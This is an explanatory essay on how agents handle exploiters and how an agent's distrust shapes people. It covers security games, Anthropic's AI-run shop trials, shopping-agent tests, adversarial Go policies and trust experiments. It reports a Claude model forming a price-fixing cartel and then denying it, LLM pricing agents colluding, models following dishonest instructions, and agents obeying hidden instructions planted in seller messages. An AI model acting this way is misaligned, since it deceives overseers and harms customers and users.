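Suppose a shop has one guard for its till and its server room. A thief gains 8 from an unguarded till or 4 from an unguarded server room, and loses 2 if the guard is there. The shop loses only 2 from a theft at the till, which is insured, but 10 from a break-in at the server room. It gains 1 if it catches the thief.

A defender that assumes an optimal attacker guards the till just under 62.5% of the time. Both targets are then worth about 1.75 to the thief, but the till is worth very slightly more, so the defender expects an attack on the till and an average loss of 0.1. But a thief who picks the server room does almost as well, and the shop then loses 5.9.

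Another defender fits a quantal response model to attackers and sets the guard's probabilities to do best against the mix of attacks it predicts. If it believes thieves choose with a precision of 2, it guards the till about 50% of the time.

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), proposed a defender that makes no estimate of how often attackers err. Their algorithm, MATCH, limits what each error can cost:

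defender's extra loss from a mistake ≤ β × attacker's own loss from it

With β set to 1, the shop guards the till 43% of the time under MATCH. A thief who picks the server room then gains 3.1 less than from the till, and the shop loses 3.1 more. Setting β to zero gives the same guarantee as maximin, and a very large β gives a strategy designed for an optimal attacker.

The table shows the shop's average payoff with different thieves.

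| Defender | Time guarding the till | Optimal thief | Precision of 2 | Precision of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal thief | 62.5% | −0.1 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Assumes a precision of 2 | 50% | −0.5 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| MATCH, with β = 1 | 43% | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Maximin | 21% | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The quantal defender does best when its estimate is right. When thieves are more careless than it estimated, it loses more than MATCH, which doesn't use an estimate.

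Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against a quantal defender in a game with eight gates and three guards. They recruited 363 people online, who played 8,823 games in 104 settings with different payoffs and earned more if their attacks succeeded. In the 100 settings generated for the study, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in six. In four older settings, it won two and drew two. Overall, it did at least as well as the quantal defender in 98 of the 104 settings, but about half of these were draws that a larger sample might have decided.

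The quantal model lost because it predicted people badly. When it wrongly predicts that few attackers will choose a gate, the defender guards that gate thinly and suffers many attacks there. Pita and colleagues tried to improve the model by re-estimating its precision separately for each of 15 settings. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, and MATCH was still significantly better in eight settings, with no significant difference in the other seven. This retest favoured MATCH somewhat, because all 15 settings were ones where it had already won. But the wide range of estimates is further evidence that a precision measured in one task may not hold in another.

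### A better model of attackers

A year later, several of the same researchers reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the quantal errors but changed what attackers were trying to maximise. Instead of calculating an expected payoff, their attacker adds up the numbers on the screen with different weights:

utility = −9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty)

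The penalty is a negative number, so a harsher penalty makes the target less attractive. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points has the same effect as cutting the reward by 2.7 points, and it reduces the target's odds of being chosen over any other by about 63%. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from only 33 people playing ten games. In 100 other settings, the model's predictions were consistent with people's choices 51% of the time, compared with 8% for the original quantal model.

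A defender using this *subjective-utility quantal response* model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 settings and significantly worse in one. The researchers then improved MATCH by measuring the attacker's mistakes with the new utility formula and using the behavioural model to choose β. Against this version, the behavioural defender won five settings and lost three. Much of the gain therefore came from describing people more accurately, and a cautious planner could use the same description.

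Online volunteers may be poor stand-ins for serious attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. These experts chose somewhat more precisely than the online players (0.91 compared with 0.77), but still far from optimally. In all 22 settings, the behavioural defender did better than one that assumed an optimal attacker, and the difference was significant in 19. Against MATCH it won six and lost three, still using the weights from the online players.

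It also needed new data when the game changed. In a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards, the defender using the old weights won eight and lost three against MATCH. After the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in that game, the defender won 11 and lost one.

Using a poor model of people can therefore be worse than using none, and a designer cannot tell whether a model is poor without testing it on people doing a similar task. Until such a test is possible, MATCH is the safer choice, though it still requires information about what attackers want. These experiments also favour behavioural models more than a real contest would, because the participants saw the guard probabilities and made quick choices for small bonuses, while a real attacker might study the defender for months. Unlike restricted Nash response, the behavioural defender has no way to limit its losses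 to an attacker who finds a gap.

The US Coast Guard had adopted a quantal model before this dispute began. In *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) describe PROTECT, a program that began scheduling patrols in the Port of Boston in April 2011. They believe it was the first real-world use of quantal response. In their experiment with human attackers, a defender that used a quantal model of the attacker beat one that assumed an optimal attacker in all seven settings, significantly so in five.

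Before PROTECT, the patrols had a weekly pattern, with a busy day and a quiet one. Afterwards the quiet day disappeared, and boats visited the most valuable areas more consistently. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. However, during the same period the crews also received better guidance on how to patrol, and people had written the earlier schedules. The deployment is decent evidence that planned randomness is better than habit, but it did not test the quantal model against any other model of attackers.

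### People who take advantage of machines

A defender expects attacks, but many agents are meant to help people. Some people treat these agents worse than they would treat a person.

In *Algorithm Exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played games such as the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but they cooperated less with it themselves. Self-protection against expected betrayal therefore can't explain the difference, which came from participants taking advantage of an AI they expected to cooperate.

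The result is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people in the United States exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative humans, while people in Japan treated the two alike. It also cites work in which AI partners got people to cooperate when those people were unsure whether they were playing with a human or a machine.

Older experiments are consistent with the American results. *The art of compensation* describes a review of more than 90 studies with computerised players, which found that people become more selfish when some of the other players are artificial. It also describes an experiment in which groups of six had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Some groups were all human, while others included three AI agents that had avoided the loss in earlier trials. The mixed groups succeeded no more often than the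 all-human groups, but their human members ended up with more money, which suggests that people contributed less and left the agents to make up the difference.

An agent that people recognise as a machine should be careful about using a prior based on how people treat each other. Senders in trust games barely profit on average, so if people returned even a tenth less to a machine than to a person, the machine would not profit from trusting them.

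### Anthropic's shop and its successors

Anthropic's AI shopkeeper had customers who were looking for its weaknesses. Anthropic reports that in the first trial, employees talked the agent into issuing discount codes and then into lowering prices it had already quoted. The agent offered a 25% staff discount, although one employee pointed out that 99% of its customers were staff. It agreed this was a problem and announced it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

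Besides showing too much goodwill, the agent missed a profitable sale, a mistake that a more suspicious agent could also have made. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

For the second trial, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was a rule requiring it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The rule kept the agent from basing prices on a customer's enthusiasm, without requiring it to think worse of its customers.

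Anthropic also added a second agent as "CEO" to manage the first, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so the CEO had many of the same weaknesses as the agent it managed.

The shop had become profitable with employees as its customers, but some of that improvement may have come from employees growing tired of pressing it for deals. It failed when Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who were new to the shop and keen to exploit it, test the set-ups from both trials. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) reports that the agent gave away a PlayStation, ordered a live fish and lost hundreds of dollars. The newsroom ended the trial after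 three weeks, according to *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* (Wilkins).

A successor called Vendo, from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, did better in 2026, when about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). It refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. It also refused when one editor produced a fake letter on hotel letterhead telling it to treat a request as officially approved.

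This is encouraging, but Vendo may have been rejecting unusual requests rather than detecting a forgery. Edible insects are harmless, and marijuana is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place. Vendo also lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the event.

Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Fortune that he doubted humans could run the original vending machine much better. His company's larger projects have had mixed results. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a news report that the company's San Francisco shop had no customers and was losing money fast. If so, the shop was failing to attract honest buyers, and better protection against dishonest ones cannot fix that.

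An agent can also become too ruthless, using the skill at spotting weakness that helps it protect itself to exploit others. Futurism describes a simulated contest between agents running vending machines, in which a later Claude model organised a price-fixing cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock.

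### Agents that shop and bargain

Shopping agents face professional sellers, who can profit from an agent's habits. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents acting for customers search for businesses, and agents acting for those businesses reply with offers. The customers' agents had a strong tendency to accept the first offer. Replying faster gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. A seller who knows about this habit can exploit it by replying first, though the habit might do little harm if offers arrived in random order.

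The Microsoft researchers also had some businesses cheat, for example by inventing credentials or reviews, or by hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics, but with the strongest hidden instructions, GPT-4o and some smaller open models sent all their payments to the cheating businesses.

Newer models still have this problem. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of the trips, although Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. Opus's result shows that an agent can avoid this trick and still shop, but the test used only one kind of trick, so Opus may not resist others.

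Agents can also lose money when nobody deceives them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees with a budget of $100 each let Claude agents trade their belongings. In some versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave about half of them a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

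Instructions to bargain aggressively didn't significantly change how often items sold. They also didn't significantly change how much sellers earned, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked for. The stronger model seems to have gained by bargaining better, not more aggressively.

The people with weaker agents did not notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Owners may therefore keep using an agent that regularly gets them worse deals. A company that wants to know whether its agent does this has to compare prices, because customers can seem as satisfied as usual even when it does.

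### Who chooses to deal with the agent

The newsroom trial is one example of how exploiters can account for a large share of an agent's encounters even if they are rare in the population. People who profit from an agent's weakness come back and tell their friends, while ordinary customers buy what they need and leave.

Suppose 1% of a shop's customers would exploit it. The shop earns $2 from each ordinary visit and loses $10 each time someone exploits it. If 100 customers each visit once a month, the 99 honest ones bring in $198 and the exploiter costs the shop $10, leaving a profit of $188. If the exploiter learns that exploiting the shop works and visits 50 times in a month, about a third of all visits are exploitative and the shop loses $302. About 20 visits by the exploiter are enough to wipe out the profit, even though 99% of customers are still honest.

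Selection can cause losses even when customers are honest and visit only once. Anthropic's staff tried to buy gold bars from the shop at below the market price. An agent might quote a price for gold that is 10% too high half the time and 10% too low the other half. Its quotes are right on average, but customers who know the market price buy only when the quote is too low, so the agent loses 10% on every sale. To avoid this, it has to consider what a customer's acceptance implies about its quote and add a margin for its own mistakes.

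People may also seek out machines to cheat them. *The art of compensation* cites an experiment in which people cheated machines more than other people, and therefore preferred to play with machines. If honest shoppers are equally happy with a human or an AI cashier but cheats prefer the AI, the AI will meet a disproportionate share of cheats.

If anyone can use a service, the agent's prior should describe the people who choose to approach it with a particular request, not the average person. That group changes with the agent's own behaviour. If the agent closes a loophole, fewer people will try to use it, which may make the precaution look unnecessary in the agent's records. When pedestrians step out because cars yield, yielding can look more necessary than it was. An agent that schedules meetings for a fixed group of colleagues is less exposed, because its mistakes don't attract new people.

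An open service such as a shop can still use ordinary assumptions in most conversations, because they involve little risk. The worst case matters for the few actions that a customer could profit from triggering repeatedly, such as issuing refunds, accepting unsupported claims or selling below cost. Limiting what any one customer can gain from these actions protects the shop without making it guess who is honest. In the $10 example, allowing one unverified refund per customer would restore the original profit of $188, even if the exploiter kept coming back.

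### The Go programs that lost to weaker players

Even a very strong agent can be exploited by an opponent selected to beat it. By the 2020s, Go programs trained by self-play were far better than any human, but this did not mean they were close to equilibrium and so almost impossible to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The attacker won nearly all its games against KataGo, though ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

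The attacker won by leading KataGo into building a large ring of stones that was in danger of capture, rather than by playing better Go in general. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. A skilled human could learn the trick and win with it unaided.

Self-play left this gap because a program practises mainly in the positions that it and its copies tend to reach, so it doesn't learn to answer an odd plan that none of them tries. A true equilibrium strategy would hold up even against bad plans that no strong player would consider. The guarantee behind the self-play of poker programs depends on keeping a tally for each decision, which is impossible in a game with as many positions as Go. A high win rate against strong opponents does not provide the same guarantee.

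Researchers later trained the Go programs against the known attack, which helped, but new attackers could then be trained to find other ways to win. A designer who relies on self-play should therefore measure exploitability directly, by training an opponent whose only goal is to beat the finished agent. If that opponent finds no weakness in a Go program, the program may still have one that the search missed, whereas the calculation for limit hold'em covered every possible opponent.

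## Whether an agent's assumptions can make people behave worse

Limits that protect an agent from exploiters also affect its honest customers, who may conclude that the agent doesn't trust them and stop trusting it in return. An agent that expects the worst could then help cause the behaviour it expected, and its records wouldn't show that it had.

### How distrust confirms itself

A version of the stag hunt shows how an agent's assumptions can make people behave worse. Each week, an agent and a trading partner each decide whether to trust the other with their stock or guard it. Each pair of payoffs lists the agent's first.

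| | Partner trusts | Partner guards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent guards | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the agent believes its partner will trust with probability *p*, it expects to earn 4*p* from trusting and 3 from guarding, so it should trust only if *p* is at least three quarters. Mutual trust and mutual guarding are both Nash equilibria, and guarding is the maximin choice.

Suppose the agent always guards. Its partner has dealt with ten other traders, nine of whom trusted, and so expects trust 90% of the time. The partner trusts the agent and earns nothing. After three such weeks, the partner has seen trust in only nine of thirteen decisions, or 69%, and starts to guard too. From then on, each side earns 3 instead of 4, and the agent's expectation is correct.

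An agent that kept learning could have noticed those three weeks of trust and changed course. An agent that has to move first doesn't get that chance. Suppose it sells goods to a buyer and can either demand cash in advance, which earns each side 3, or ship first. If it ships first, the buyer can pay, which earns each side 4, or default, which leaves the agent with 0 and the buyer with 3. This buyer would pay, because 4 is more than 3. But an agent that expects a default will demand cash every week and never learn that the buyer would have paid.

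Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* as one in which each player best responds to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens in the game but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. In a Nash equilibrium, the agent would also have to be right about how the buyer would respond to a shipment, so it would ship.

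The agent can escape by shipping once on credit to test its belief. If it thinks the buyer would pay with probability *p*, that first shipment earns 3 − 4*p* less on average than demanding cash. If the buyer pays and keeps paying, the agent earns 1 more in every later week than it would with cash. The test is worthwhile at *p* = 0.5 if more than two weeks of trade will follow it, and at *p* = 0.2 if more than eleven will. A worst-case planner never runs the test, however long the relationship might last.

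The damage can spread to people who never deal with the agent. In the stag hunt, trusting strangers is the better choice only if at least three quarters of them trust. If more than a quarter of the traders people meet are agents that always guard, and people can't tell which traders are agents, everyone does better to guard against everyone. Two people who would have got 4 each by trusting each other then get 3 each. If people can recognise the agents, they can guard against only them, which is one practical reason for agents to identify themselves.

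### What people learn when they withhold trust

People seem to get stuck this way too. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game for money. According to *The Trust Gap*, a summary of the study by the psychologist Dean, each of the 120 participants watched 56 videos and could hand over €7.50, which would grow to €30. The stranger would then decide whether to return half.

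Participants expected 52% of the strangers to return the money, but 80% did. Handing over €7.50 would bring back an average of €7.80 at the expected rate, which is hardly worth the risk, but €12 at the actual rate.

Some participants learned a stranger's decision only if they had trusted that stranger, while others always learned it. The second group raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money in 70% of cases, while those with one-sided feedback stayed more cynical. This is good evidence that one-sided feedback sustains cynicism, but it doesn't explain where the cynicism came from, since participants arrived with it. The strangers were also unusually trustworthy. In Berg and colleagues' trust game, only about half of the receivers returned more than their partner had sent, so an expectation of 52% would have been about right.

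Evidence may also have less effect on people who start out suspicious. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, found that people generally adjusted their trust to how much their partner returned. But they learned less when experimenters had first led them to think the partner was untrustworthy.

Removing all risk from an exchange can prevent trust from growing. In three experiments, pairs of Canadian undergraduates played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pairs who played for real money and could see each other's choices cooperated more and came to trust each other more than pairs who played for nothing and chose in secret. The experiments changed the money and the secrecy together, so it is hard to say which mattered. A platform that guarantees every transaction might protect its users but give them no reason to trust each other.

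### The hidden costs of control

An agent usually protects itself by controlling what the other side can do. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) measured how people respond to such control. A worker had 120 points and chose how many to give to an employer, who received twice that number. Before the worker chose, the employer could impose a minimum. A selfish worker would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so an employer who expects selfishness should always impose one. Each worker said in advance how much they would give in either case.

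| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given under the minimum | Average given without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Setting a minimum stopped selfish workers from giving nothing, but many others gave less than they would have given freely. The employer's average income fell by half with the lowest minimum, while the two effects nearly cancelled out with the highest. Most of the workers who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

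An employer who always imposed the minimum of 5 would see workers give 12 on average, with many giving close to the minimum. Those records would seem to show that workers need controlling.

*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2025) repeated the experiment four times and again found hidden costs, but they were weaker and usually too small to outweigh what the employer gained from the minimum. The reaction to distrust therefore seems real, but its size depends on who takes part and how.

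The hidden cost of control also depends on how the employer exercises it. In other experiments, the cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports smaller costs when a restriction applied to everyone in advance than when it targeted a particular person. An agent that asks every customer for a receipt may therefore offend fewer customers than one that asks only those it suspects, even though it checks far more.

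### Fines at day-care centres

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied a penalty outside the laboratory, at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. These centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

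| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. A popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The service was cheap at a time when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

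Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents could not rule out a severe response, such as the centre expelling their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. Parents tested this by coming late more often over three or four weeks, saw no further reaction, and carried on. They had no reason to stop when the fine was removed, because they still knew that the centre was lenient.

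This second explanation matters for an agent that publishes its limits. In the previous section's example, a shop restored its monthly profit of $188 by allowing each of its 100 customers one unverified refund. If honest customers read that limit as permission, each one who claims a refund instead of making an ordinary purchase costs the shop $12, so sixteen such customers would eliminate the profit.

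The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the fine removed guilt, the centre should have appealed to parents' consideration for the teachers. If it removed uncertainty, a much larger fine would have worked. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that nobody would come late if the fine were very large.

Later evidence for the result is mixed. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, found the same pattern at ten centres over 18 weeks, this time with records for each family. Lateness rose most in families that had often been late before the fine, so the fine worsened existing lateness more than it made punctual parents late. But when other researchers described the day-care problem to people online, respondents said a fine would make them come late less often, and they returned to their original answers once the fine was removed, showing little sign of losing their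 social motives. These hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents. Still, the original team ran both field studies, in one country and with one small fine, so it would be rash to expect most penalties to backfire.

### Whether studying economics makes people selfish

The workers and parents in these studies faced actual controls. Researchers have also studied economics students, who spend years with models in which everyone is self-interested, to see whether the assumption alone can change how people behave.

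In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan reported that economics majors defected in 60% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 39% for other students. They also asked students to predict, at the start and end of a term, how honestly they would behave in situations such as finding a lost envelope of money. Predicted honesty fell more often in a microeconomics class that emphasised game theory than in an astronomy class.

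But economics majors may have differed from other students before they began the subject. Carter and Irons (1991) found in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?* that first-year economics students already played the ultimatum game more selfishly than other students, and that the gap did not widen with further study.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) doubted that what people say and how they play games reveal much about how they really behave. They left addressed envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, and students returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes. With only 32 envelopes in each group, this is weak evidence that economics students are more honest than others, but it doesn't suggest that they are less honest.

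Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2021) made a better comparison by measuring how students changed over a term. Taking intermediate microeconomics had no detectable effect on how selfish students were or how selfish they thought other people were. Most of the difference between economists and others is therefore probably due to more selfish people choosing economics. An agent is unlikely to do much harm by describing people as self-interested, but treating them as if they were seems riskier.

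### Control by algorithm

All this evidence comes from people dealing with other people, or with institutions that people run. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) directly tested whether people react the same way to a machine.

Online workers had 90 seconds to move sliders to their midpoints, and earned 12 points for each correct one. Under control, which set a minimum number of correct sliders, workers who fell short earned nothing. In some pairs the employer decided whether to impose the minimum, and in others an algorithm decided for them. Afterwards, the workers could entrust some of their money to the employer.

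When the employer imposed the minimum, workers performed better, but they were less likely to trust the employer with any money afterwards. When the algorithm imposed it, their performance did not improve, and they seemed to resent the control less. (Kosfeld and Falk's workers lost money with every point they gave, while these workers were paid for their output, which probably explains why control by a person raised performance here.)

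This is somewhat reassuring about automated suspicion, since people may not take offence at a decision that no person made about them. But the algorithm was a coin toss, and the workers knew only that an algorithm would decide. A language model that reads a customer's messages and asks for proof of their story is much more like a suspicious person. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite three meta-analyses of electronic monitoring at work, which found more stress and no consistent gain in performance.

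No experiment has yet had people interact with a deliberately distrustful AI agent and then measured how they treat each other. The claim that such agents would make people less trusting is therefore inferred from the human studies, and Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's result gives some reason to think the effect could be smaller with machines.

### Cars that steer other drivers

An agent can also treat people badly without distrusting them, if it assumes they will always give way. Some planners for self-driving cars predict how a human driver would best respond to each path the car might take, then choose the path whose predicted response works best for the car. These planners treat the car as the leader and the driver as a follower who takes the car's plan as fixed.

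In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) simulated highway driving with a planner that counted on its influence over the driver of another car. The planner's car tried to merge into the other lane before it had finished overtaking, and the two cars collided. The other driver could not see several seconds into the planner's plan, so they didn't make room in time.

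The alternative from Fisac and colleagues models the car and the human driver as continually reacting to each other, and it allows for human error. With it, the autonomous car merged safely. But in an overtaking test, the car first drove up close behind the human's car to give the driver a reason to change lanes, and changed lanes itself only if the driver stayed put. Fisac and colleagues call this a "tailgating" strategy. The more accurate model of people made the car safer but also better at putting pressure on them. Whether the car applies that pressure depends on its objective, which can include a penalty for discourtesy.

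Other agents are explicitly designed to influence people. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes a car that approaches a junction and moves so as to persuade a human driver to let it go first. The planner models a yielding driver as a maximin player, assumes that the driver might switch between leading and yielding after watching the car, and keeps the predicted chance of a collision below a set limit.

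Each time this planner recalculates, it assumes that the driver has no expectation about whether the car will yield, so it ignores what people could learn from meeting many such cars. They might start yielding to all of them, or learn that the cars back down when a driver refuses to yield. They might also become pushier with other human drivers. Nobody has tested these possibilities, because both planners have been run only with simulated drivers, whose driving style never changes.

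### Delegating a lie

The clearest evidence that AI agents can make people less honest concerns the people who use them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to do the reporting. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

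Someone who moves a setting towards profit can leave the lying to the machine and think little about it, whereas writing a rule to report every 1 as a 6 is plainly a decision to lie.

Participants also gave written instructions to language models and to human assistants. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than the human assistants did, even though the humans would have earned money by complying. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the task worked better than general reminders about ethics.

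The models behaved as if they could trust the person instructing them to want something acceptable, and suspicion of others played no part in this. An agent that checks what its user means by "maximise profit" would remove the vagueness that users find convenient, but it would sometimes question an honest user.

### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

Agents that cooperate with each other can also harm people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate, but their profits usually ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

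The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. Each had learned that undercutting starts a price war, so neither undercut. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so some critics doubted that it would happen in a real market.

Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 soon reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The agents' written plans included concerns about starting price wars.

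Evidence also comes from German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Margins rose at stations with competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Collusion would produce this pattern, although the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from how their prices moved.

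Customers can pay too much without becoming less honest or trusting, so high prices don't in themselves make people behave worse. But they do show that a more trusting model of others isn't always better for the public. If a seller's agent wrongly expects its rival to ignore a price cut, it will make the cut and customers will benefit.

### When too much trust does the damage

In public-goods games, contributions tend to fall when nobody can punish free riders, and people exploit machines that cooperate no matter how they are treated. An agent that trusts everyone can therefore make people behave worse, just as one that trusts nobody can.

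The seller that ships before payment shows why. Suppose defaulting is worth 6 instead of 3 to the buyer in the week it happens, while paying is still worth 4. If the seller keeps shipping whatever the buyer does, the buyer's best response is never to pay. Other customers who hear about this may also see less reason to pay.

Now suppose that after one default, the agent permanently requires that buyer to pay cash. Buying for cash is worth 3 a week to the buyer. As with the two suspects whom the police keep arresting, the threat makes paying the better choice if the relationship is likely enough to last. Here, the chance of another week's trade must be above two thirds. The buyer's honesty then depends on the agent's willingness to withdraw trust. At the day-care centres, by contrast, parents learned that behaving worse did not bring a harsher response.

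An agent that ships first and demands cash up front only after a buyer defaults earns 4 a week from a buyer who pays, and it learns that the buyer is willing to pay. It loses 3 once to a buyer who never pays. The agent can announce this rule to all buyers in advance, so that no honest buyer has reason to feel singled out. The rule works only if the agent can recognise a defaulter who comes back, because a buyer who can open a new account every week will never have to pay.
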